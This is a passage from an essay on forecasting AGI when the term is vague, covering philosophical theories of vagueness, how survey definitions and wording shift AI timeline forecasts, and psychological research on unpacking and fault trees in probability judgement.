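Keefe objects that the formula uses the actual degrees of truth, which are the same for everyone. Suppose Bob and Cam both know Tek's height, which is borderline tall, and Bob is a little more inclined to call him tall. Bob seems to believe that Tek is tall to a higher degree than Cam does, but Smith's formula gives them the same degree of belief because they agree on all the facts. The obvious fix is to replace the true curve with each person's own estimate of it. In practice, a forecaster like Clara has to use an estimate anyway, because she can't measure *v*(80). Keefe doubts that any fix will yield a systematic theory, because people's tendencies to act on a belief are too messy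 to capture in one number.

The rule for combining claims causes more trouble. Smith, like many degree theorists, gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, and "Tek is tall" is true to degree 0.5 while "Tim is tall" is true to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" is also true to degree 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not" gets 0.4, the same as "Tim and Tek are both tall", even though Tek is taller. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, finds another implausible consequence. If a claim is half true, so is the claim joined to its own denial, and someone who knew this would have to be 50% confident in a contradiction.

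Keeping the degrees but dropping the rule avoids both results. Edgington's degrees of truth, which she calls verities, combine as probabilities do, so a contradiction always gets 0. Williams recommends supervaluational degrees, which measure how many of the sharpenings make a sentence true. No sharpening of "tall" includes Tim and leaves out the taller Tek, so the sentence saying that Tim is tall and Tek is not also gets 0. This doesn't affect Clara's 40%, because she is forecasting a single claim. It would matter if she wanted the probability of AGI and mass unemployment together, because both terms have borderline cases.

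### When the formulas give the same number

The epistemicist's formula has P(*b* ≤ *x*) where the degree theorist's has *v*(*x*). If these two curves are equal at every level of capability, the formulas give the same answer whatever Clara expects of AI. If the curves differ, the formulas still give the same answer when the curves have the same average, weighted by *f*.

A supervaluationist can also reach the same figure by giving each cut-off a weight *g*(*t*), with the weights adding up to 1, and averaging the answers:

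∫ *g*(*t*) · P*ₜ* d*t* = ∫ *f*(*x*) · *G*(*x*) d*x*

Here *G*(*x*) is the total weight on cut-offs at or below *x*. The left side is the probability that AI passes each cut-off, averaged over the cut-offs by weight. The right side is the total weight on the cut-offs that a given level of AI passes, averaged over the possible levels by probability. The two sides are equal because they add up the same quantities in a different order. So a forecaster's "40%" could be the chance of passing a hidden boundary, an average degree of truth, or a weighted average over definitions, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

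The differences become clear once the test results are known. Suppose that at the end of 2030, the best system does exactly 80% of the tasks. An epistemicist with the squared curve still thinks there is a 25% chance that the system is AGI. A degree theorist with the same curve is no longer uncertain and holds that the claim is true to degree 0.25.

This can affect decisions too. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a short paper forthcoming in *Erkenntnis*, argues against Smith that two rational people with identical preferences and the same overall degree of belief can make different decisions. In an invented example, two ministers each believe to degree 0.4 that their country's new system is AGI. One expects it to be clearly AGI or clearly not, and will see the test results next month. The other has already seen the results and knows that it is a borderline case. The first minister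 has a good reason to postpone an expensive decision for a month, but the second does not, because no more results are coming.

### Schiffer: ambivalence as a separate kind of belief

Stephen Schiffer thinks that uncertainty and vagueness produce two different attitudes, which he calls standard partial belief and vagueness-related partial belief, and that adding them together is a mistake. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, explains the difference with coins. Someone about to flip a coin is uncertain how it will land. Someone looking at a borderline shiny coin is ambivalent, pulled towards calling it shiny and towards calling it not shiny, without thinking that the truth definitely lies on one side.

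Partial beliefs in vague claims combine differently from probabilities. The chance that two fair coins both land heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if one coin is borderline shiny and another is borderline old, someone who half-believes each description doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the one is shiny and the other old. Wright gives a similar example in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*. A metal cube is on the border between red and orange, and between warm and hot. People would probably be no more reluctant to agree that it is orange and warm than to agree that it is orange.

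Someone can have both attitudes to one claim. Schiffer's basic law, with S for standard and V for vagueness-related partial belief, is

S(*p*) + S(not-*p*) + V(*p*) + V(not-*p*) = 1.

For Clara, S(AGI) is 0.25 and S(no AGI) is 0.30. The remaining 0.45 is ambivalence. If she leans against calling borderline systems AGI as strongly as the squared curve describes, this ambivalence divides into V(AGI) = 0.15 and V(no AGI) = 0.30. On this account, her "40% chance of AGI" combines 25 points of uncertainty and 15 points of ambivalence. Schiffer would report the two amounts separately.

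MacFarlane thinks that two dimensions of belief are a promising addition to the standard theory, but shows that Schiffer's rules for combining claims don't always obey the basic law. In one example, John is partly uncertain and partly ambivalent about whether Frank is bald and, separately, about whether Mary is tall. MacFarlane uses Schiffer's method to work out all eight figures, then applies Schiffer's rules to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall". The four results should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.97. This shows that nobody yet has a full set of rules for this kind of belief.

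Wright also doubts that vagueness-related belief explains what vagueness is. We can imagine someone who makes every judgement with complete conviction, even if they reverse it the next day. If their pattern of verdicts on borderline cases were otherwise normal, it would be odd to deny that they understood the words. This counts against Schiffer's use of such belief to define vagueness, but not against Clara keeping her 25 points and her 15 points apart, which requires only the basic law.

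### Field: credences that add up to less than one

Clara thinks that no evidence could settle whether a system at 80% is AGI. Field concludes that she shouldn't put any confidence in either answer for such a system. In Field's model, the degree of belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true:

Q(*A*) = P(determinately *A*)

Clara's credence in AGI by 2030 is then 25%, and her credence in no AGI by 2030 is 30%. These add up to 55%, and the remaining 45% is the probability of a borderline outcome. For Field, to treat a question as possibly indeterminate is just to have credences in the answer and its negation that add up to less than 100%. A forecaster with this view who gave AGI a 40% chance would mean a 40% chance of clear AGI, and would leave open how much of the other 60% was the chance of clearly no AGI.

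Field also states the same attitude as an interval from Q(*A*) to 1 − Q(not-*A*). Clara's interval would run from 25% to 70%, the same as the supervaluationist's.

On Field's view, if Clara knew that the best system in 2030 would do 80% of the tasks, she would have zero credence in AGI and zero credence in no AGI. She would still be certain that there would either be AGI or not, because Field keeps standard logic. Field defends this seemingly paradoxical combination with an example from mathematics. The number −1 has two square roots, and mathematicians call one of them *i*. Suppose someone gives the roots new names, "/" and "\". The roots are structurally identical, so nothing could settle which of them is *i*. It therefore makes sense to be sure that *i* is one or the other while putting no confidence in either answer.

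Ordinary judgement gives Field some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who admits a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" also admits not knowing that it is seaworthy, and so should be less confident that it is. But Field's model seems to lose information that a forecaster might want. A system that does 89% of the tasks and one that does 71% both get a credence of zero, although the first is almost clearly AGI and the second almost clearly not. Clara can give them different credences only if she is unsure whether they are borderline. If she gives the 89% system a 60% chance of being a clear case of AGI, her credence that it is AGI is 60%.

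Most forecasting platforms can't record credences like these. If Clara entered 25% on a form with one box for the probability of AGI, the platform would count the other 75% as her probability of no AGI, which is more than twice what she believes.

The table shows, for each theory, Clara's forecast and what she should think if the best system turns out to do exactly 80% of the tasks. It uses the squared curve for theories that need a curve.

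| Theory | Forecast of AGI by 2030 | After a result of exactly 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | 40% | 25% chance that it is AGI |
| Supervaluationism | 25% to 70% | AGI on some sharpenings, not on others |
| Degrees of truth | 40% | True to degree 0.25 |
| Schiffer | 25% standard, 15% vagueness-related | 25% vagueness-related |
| Field | 25% for, 30% against | 0% for, 0% against |

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

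Clara put the start of the clear cases at 90%, but there is no important difference between 89.9% and 90%, so "clearly AGI" looks as vague as "AGI". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with twilight, which lies between day and night but has no exact beginning. The third category was meant to avoid a sharp line between yes and no, but if it has sharp edges, it creates two such lines, and adding more categories adds more lines.

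An epistemicist can say that the limit of the clear cases is another boundary we can't locate. Degree theorists find it awkward to say exactly where the degree of truth reaches 1. Smith replies, as Williams explains, that a language has many acceptable interpretations, which put that point in slightly different places, and that our usage doesn't determine which one is correct. Smith uses degrees to explain vagueness and treats the remaining freedom about their exact values as a separate, milder kind of indeterminacy. Mahtani argues that supervaluationists can accommodate higher-order vagueness in a way that people who use imprecise credences can't.

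Field's model allows for cases in which it is indeterminate whether a system is borderline. Suppose 10 of the 45 percentage points Clara gives to "borderline" are of this kind. Her credences in "clearly AGI", "clearly not AGI" and "borderline" are then 25%, 30% and 35%, which add up to only 90% even with "borderline" included as an option.

Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, attributes the illusion to a misunderstanding of ordinary vagueness. In the essay on Schiffer, Wright holds that a competent speaker may sincerely answer yes or no about a borderline case wherever it falls in a sorites series, and that there is no case on which everyone must withhold judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people never talk about borderline borderline cases, and that a minority of fluent speakers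 will readily draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless, and that "borderline" generates a sorites argument of its own.

A forecaster can measure how much this matters without taking a side. Each percentage point of capability in Clara's borderline region accounts for 2.25 points of probability. If the clear cases of AGI begin at 88% instead of 90%, her lower figure rises from 25% to 29.5%. If the clear cases of its absence end at 72% instead of 70%, her upper figure falls from 70% to 65.5%. Together, these changes in what counts as "clearly" reduce the 45-point gap created by the vagueness of "AGI" by 9 points. Most forecasts of AI in 2030 are uncertain by more than that for other reasons, so Clara can safely round her three numbers and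 ignore the vagueness of "clearly".

### Whether a bet on a borderline claim makes sense

Many theorists measure a degree of belief by the price at which someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Wright thinks this measure is clearly unsuitable for borderline cases, because they have no outcome, so there is nothing to bet on. Epistemicists think borderline cases do have an outcome, but nobody can ever learn it, so nobody can collect on the ticket.

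People still bet on vague claims, and they can specify in the contract what happens in a borderline case. The ticket then has an ordinary expected value, which depends partly on the contract. If the ticket pays in proportion to the degree of truth, Clara's fair price is 40 cents, which matches Smith's expected truth value. In support of the thesis, Smith cites a Dutch book argument by Peter Milne, which is meant to show that anyone with other degrees of belief would accept bets that together are certain to lose them money.

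Whether Field's credences can be exploited in this way depends on what the tickets pay in borderline cases. Suppose Clara sells a ticket on AGI for 25 cents and a ticket on no AGI for 30 cents. If exactly $1 is always due on the two tickets together, she collects 55 cents and loses 45 cents whatever happens. But if neither ticket pays in a borderline case, she can expect to pay out 25 + 30 = 55 cents, so her prices are fair. Even if $1 is always due, she can avoid a sure loss by paying at most 25 cents for the AGI ticket and selling it for at least 70 cents. For the other ticket, the limits are 30 and 75 cents.

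A betting price on a vague claim is informative only to someone who knows the rule for borderline cases. "AGI by 2030" could trade at 25 cents in one market and 70 cents in another because their rules differ, even if the traders in both hold the same views about AI.

### Reporting a forecast without choosing a theory

Clara can publish her forecast without deciding which theory of vagueness is right. She can report 25% for a clear yes, 45% for borderline and 30% for a clear no, and describe one or two systems that she counts as borderline. Readers can then work out the forecast under whichever of these theories they hold, although epistemicists and degree theorists will have to supply their own weight for the borderline cases.

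If a survey or website accepts only one number, she can state the weight next to it, as in "40%, counting borderline systems as one third". Each change of 0.1 in the weight moves her answer by 4.5 points, so readers who prefer another weight can adjust the figure. Someone who is given only "40%" can ask the forecaster how likely a clear yes is and how likely a clear no is.

If the same choice is best at every probability from 25% to 70%, the vagueness of "AGI" makes no difference to the decision. Otherwise, it usually helps to set the word aside and look at consequences. Suppose, to extend the invented example, that a pension fund expects AI to cost it $10 billion in the clear-yes futures, $6 billion on average in the borderline ones and $1 billion in the clear-no ones. Its expected cost is 0.25 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.30 × 1 = $5.5 billion. The fund can calculate this without deciding whether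 a system that does 80% of the tasks is AGI.

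## Measuring how much the definition moves the forecast

Clara's answer could be anywhere from 25% to 70% depending on the definition, without any change in what she expected of AI. To find out whether two forecasters disagree about AI or only about what the word means, someone has to ask each of them for a forecast under both definitions.

Suppose Dana gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance and Emil gives it 20%. Dana means AI that can do most office work. Emil means AI that can do every job, plumbing included. Each of them then answers the other's question:

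| | Most office work | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 70% | 30% |
| Emil | 55% | 20% |

They are 15 points apart on Dana's definition and 10 points apart on Emil's. Only 10 to 15 of the original 50 points therefore reflect different views about AI, and the threshold accounts for the rest. If D and E are their probabilities, *a* is Dana's definition and *b* is Emil's, then

D(*a*) − E(*b*) = [D(*a*) − E(*a*)] + [E(*a*) − E(*b*)].

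The first bracket is how much they disagree about the world (15 points), and the second is how much the threshold changes Emil's forecast (35 points). Using Emil's definition as the common one gives 10 points for the disagreement and 40 for the threshold, so both splits are worth reporting.

In a large group, each person can answer about every definition. This shows whether each person's answers are consistent, although people who see the definitions side by side may adjust their answers to appear so. The organisers can avoid that by randomly assigning one definition to each respondent. Comparing two published surveys is a much weaker method, because the people, the date and the form of the question usually change along with the definition.

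It also helps to change one feature of the definition at a time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, contains two definitions of its milestone. One requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The other requires them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definitions differ in the share of tasks, the comparison group and the cost requirement, so a gap between the two forecasts wouldn't show which difference mattered.

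### Every task or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, and 2,778 of them took part in October 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". The first milestone arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

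Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. (The 2016 results first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).)

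| Wave | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks.

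Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. One possible explanation is that only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". But for this alone to explain the gap, researchers would have to think there was at least a two-thirds chance of such disruption by 2037. The average curve for tasks reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it is at roughly 30% in 2037, when the curve for occupations reaches only 10%.

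The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, the occupations group was asked when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be replaced. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case may well give a later date for the whole economy. In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines.

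That last misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues say the occupations milestone "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly ruled out that requirement. Language models drafted most of their report, and the people who checked it didn't correct the mistake.

If respondents misread the question, the two dates are for different milestones. If the examples swayed them, both dates are for the same milestone, and the gap between them reflects how unstable the answers are. AI Impacts could test the second explanation by asking half of the tasks group the same questions about occupations first.

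Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. A randomly chosen half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave their probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead. Both groups had the same definition of the tasks milestone, but the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second's after 34. Two surveys with identical definitions could therefore differ by 17 years just because one asked for dates and the other for probabilities. This doesn't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the table combines answers to both forms of the question.

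The 2023 wave's date for AI doing every task was 13 years earlier than that of a survey only 14 months before, so views could easily have moved as far again in the three years since. Respondents most often named computing and mathematics jobs as the last to be automated, and AI has since become much better at writing software. The dates 2047 and 2116 are therefore unreliable evidence of what researchers now expect, but the gap between the wordings is still informative because it appeared in all three waves. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and its *FAQ* of October 2025 listed the results as "coming soon".

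### Asking whether Nick Bostrom would call it AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. One question took a different approach to the definition of AGI by leaving it to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. Forecasters predicted whether he would affirm by a given year that AGI exists, so they had to consider both how capable AI would be and where he would draw the line. An epistemicist would also have to predict where the line falls, but in this case people can ask Bostrom where he draws it.

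The superforecasters also gave forecasts for three similar milestones. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these medians:

| Milestone | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI": one system passes four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
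| Transformative AI: world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 |

The probability that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070 must be at least 20.5%, the figure for 2050. The answers for 2070 range from 3.8% to at least 50%, and a journalist could have reported any of them as the superforecasters' view of powerful AI.

Much of this spread could be coherent. A system might pass four tests long before it could replace every worker, and Bostrom might be satisfied somewhere in between. But the last two answers come from a survey after the tournament, with no incentives for accuracy and no team discussion, and some answers in that survey contradict each other. The superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. The experts' medians were 16% and 10%. The medians could not have fallen if every respondent had given the later deadline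 at least as high a probability as the earlier one, so at least some respondents must have given incoherent answers. A gap between forecasts under two definitions includes this kind of noise.

### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The June 2026 results from its panel use a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

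Those dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability of that happening, and the median answer was 80% in both groups. The experts' overall probability for 2050 is therefore about 0.5 × 80% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This treats the two medians as if they came from one typical expert.) As with Bostrom, panellists also had to predict other people's verdicts. A footnote in the same article gives another definition, under which AI must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

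The panel's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task" in three ways: it leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail some tasks and lets it cost more than people. Yet the experts' date is three years later than the one in the 2023 survey, even though AI improved in between. The panel's definition also sets a tougher comparison group, and the two surveys differ in their respondents and the form of the question, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the definition. Its effect is just as unclear in a comparison with the February summit, whose guests gave a median of 2033 for AI that could automate more than 90% of roles. To measure it, someone would have to ask those guests the panel's question.

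Comparing two answers from the same panel is more useful. In the same wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to these two levels, with 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it arriving by 2039. The gap is rough because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, but the experts seem to think AI could transform society before most of them would agree that it is AGI.

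### One forecaster, several milestones

Some forecasters publish dates for more than one milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. His median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030 in the curve Toby Ord reproduced earlier in 2026. Moving from the first definition to the second adds about two years to Kokotajlo's forecast.

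It would be a mistake to add two years to everyone else's forecast. If capability rises by *r* points a year on some scale, the time between thresholds *x*₁ and *x*₂ is

(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / *r*.

A ten-point gap between two thresholds takes two years to close at five points a year, and twenty years at half a point a year. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research, so his dates for the thresholds are close together. For someone who expects slow progress, the same change of definition could add decades. Each forecaster therefore has to work out how many years a change of definition adds to their own forecast.

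New evidence can move a date as much as a new definition does. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In November, after seeing METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The definition of the milestone hadn't changed, so the new forecast reflected a change in their views about AI.

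### Averaging people who mean different things

Organisations often pool forecasts by averaging the individual curves, as AI Impacts does. This works if everyone has answered the same question. Suppose instead that ten forecasters agree completely about the future. All of them expect a weak form of AGI around 2032 and a strong form around 2048, with a standard deviation of two years for each. A survey asks them about "AGI", and half take it to mean the weak form and half the strong. The variance of the pooled forecast is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between their central dates:

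2² + 8² = 68.

The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of about 8.2 years, four times that of any of the ten experts' own forecasts. Its mean is 2040, when none of them expects either milestone. A reader would conclude that the experts are deeply unsure about AI, although they disagree only about how to define a word.

Forecasts in real pools vary a lot from person to person. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that this variation makes up about half of the total in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and uncertainty within each person's forecast makes up the other half. The panel spells out its definitions, which limits differences of interpretation but doesn't eliminate them.

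The best correction is to ask everyone about each definition and pool the answers separately. In the example, this gives two narrow curves, one around 2032 and one around 2048. If the survey has room for only one question, respondents can state the threshold they used, and the organisers can pool only answers that used similar thresholds. Showing the spread of individual answers also helps. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the AI Impacts data and prefers to plot the median response with the middle half of responses around it. This shows that respondents disagree, but not whether they disagree about AI or about the wording.

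If nobody recorded the definitions, no later analysis can recover them. Ten people who agree about AI progress but define AGI differently could give the same answers, half around 2032 and half around 2048, as ten people who share a definition but disagree about progress. Even with every individual answer, an analyst couldn't tell the two groups apart. The only remedy is to ask the respondents what they meant, and by then they may have forgotten or changed their minds.

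Sometimes the direction of the error is still clear. If *W* is the weakest definition anyone used and *S* is the strongest, the pooled probability for any date must lie between the group's average probability for *S* and its average for *W*, but these bounds alone don't determine where in that range it falls. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* makes a similar complaint about a forecast by Karnofsky. He accepted that the probabilities he drew on were underestimates for his own milestone, but did not consider this a major issue. The paper calls for a justification, because the error could be large if his milestone would arrive much sooner than the one in the technical reports.

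### Disagreement under a shared definition

Most of the disagreement between forecasters often remains after they agree on a definition. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Ord's essay for Forethought shows their curves, which have similar shapes but very different medians. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was once 2027, while Erdil has since given 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord suggests averaging the three curves, which is reasonable because they answer the same question, and the broad result would reflect real uncertainty about AI.

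Even when two groups answered different questions, we can sometimes rule out the definition as the whole explanation for their different forecasts. The tournament's test for "advanced AI" was stricter than Metaculus's test for weak AGI and less strict than its test for strong AGI. In October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. If the groups had differed only in the threshold they were given, the tournament's medians would have fallen between these dates. Its superforecasters said 2060 and its experts 2046, so both must have expected slower AI progress than the Metaculus forecasters did.

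Discussion doesn't always make forecasts converge either. Over the four months of the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, but among the AI experts it grew by 35%. Hadshar had data from only nine AI experts, so the increase may not mean much, but their forecasts did not converge even though they had the same written criteria throughout.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They cite expert forecasts of whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. What counts as success is much less open to dispute there, yet the lower quartile of the forecasts was 30% and the upper quartile was 81%.

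## Listing the outcomes between yes and no

Two forecasters who share a definition of AGI and the same evidence can still give different probabilities because one is working from a longer list of possible outcomes. A partition is a list of outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI by 2035" form a partition, and so does a longer list that divides "no AGI by 2035" into several outcomes. In probability theory, dividing the list this way doesn't change the probability of AGI by 2035, but it often changes the probability people give.

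Suppose a forecaster called Farah has to give the probability of AGI by 2035, and the question's rule counts only clear cases as a yes. If she used all her evidence, it would support a 15% chance of AGI, a 60% chance of something in between and a 25% chance of a clear no. But she might reason like this:

1. She pictures a world with AGI and a world much like today's.
2. She asks how strongly her evidence supports each picture, and the answer is 15 to 25.
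3. She divides the whole 100% between them in that ratio, which gives AGI 15 / (15 + 25) = 37.5%.

Farah's answer of 37.5% is far too high because she didn't think of the intermediate outcomes, which the rule counts as a no. If the rule had counted them as a yes, her evidence would have supported 75%, and her answer would have been far too low. The direction of the error depends on whether the forgotten outcomes count as a yes or a no.

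### Fault trees with missing branches

The best-known experiment on forgotten outcomes is about cars that won't start. It used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. One group of students saw a tree with six named causes of starting failure, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Both groups read in the instructions that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

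Most of the failures that belonged to the missing branches went to the remaining branches, when they should have moved to "all other problems". For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting system, ignition and mischief branches were missing. The researchers then repeated the experiment with mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | What it should have been |
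|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics' "other" category rose by 41% of the amount it should have, compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still missed more than half of the change.

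In a second study, people who saw a short tree also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely. A forecaster who lists the routes to an AI takeover but omits some important ones could similarly underestimate the overall chance of a takeover.

How a tree groups the causes also matters. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original 1978 paper) reports that a branch seemed more important when presented as two separate branches.

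### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, give the formula for the judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against an alternative *A*:

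P(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)]

Here *s* is support, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Farah's 37.5% came from this formula, with support of 15 for AGI and only 25 for "no AGI".

Unpacking means replacing a broad description with a list of its parts. According to the theory, this can add support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or by making familiar ones more prominent. People should therefore judge a hypothesis more probable when it is unpacked and less probable when its alternative is.

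Tversky and Koehler tested this with causes of death. People who judged the chance that someone had died of natural causes gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

Doctors also judge illnesses less likely when a list doesn't name them. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. The doctors all knew that she could have only one illness and that their probabilities had to add up to 100%. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two more illnesses. They gave those three and "none of the above"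 a combined average of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

Another of their experiments is closer to an AI milestone, because the outcomes were ranges on a single scale. Fifty-two expert doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man of 67 who had just had a heart attack, and each judged one prognosis:

| Prognosis | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
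| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

These add up to 164%. The doctors must all have known that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to each doctor focusing on the range in the question and giving it too much weight. A survey that asks different people about different levels of AI ability could likewise collect probabilities that can't all be right.

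The doctors' high total doesn't seem to come from taking the mention of a prognosis as a hint that it was likely. When the researchers asked 149 medical students about the same man, half judged his chance of surviving the hospital stay and half judged his chance of dying there. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. If people simply exaggerated the chance of whatever they were asked about, this total would also have been well over 100%. Tversky and Koehler also ruled out hints by asking what share of couples have a given number of children, with each person using the last digit of their own telephone number as that number. Everyone knew that chance had picked the number, but the average estimates still added up to more than 100%.

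Political experts are also prone to this. Philip Tetlock had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). The probabilities they then gave to the possible futures added up to well over 100%. The specialists most willing to consider rival views, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their totals the most.

An organisation that spends a day developing takeover scenarios should therefore expect its staff to give those scenarios higher probabilities afterwards, even if they have learned nothing new about AI. The staff need to adjust their figures to add up to 100%, but if they have spent the morning on a coup by AI systems and five minutes on everything else, the coup will probably still get too large a share.

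The effect can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% said they would. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did, although the patient and her symptoms were the same.

### Unpacking can lower a judgement

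Describing an outcome in more detail doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and still others "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions describe the same possibility. Across the items, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a likely example like tarantulas, and 44.6% with an unlikely one like horses.

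The researchers also had some students memorise a list of words that included the example before they answered the question without the example. This made no difference, so having horses in mind was not enough to lower the answer, and the example had to be part of the question.

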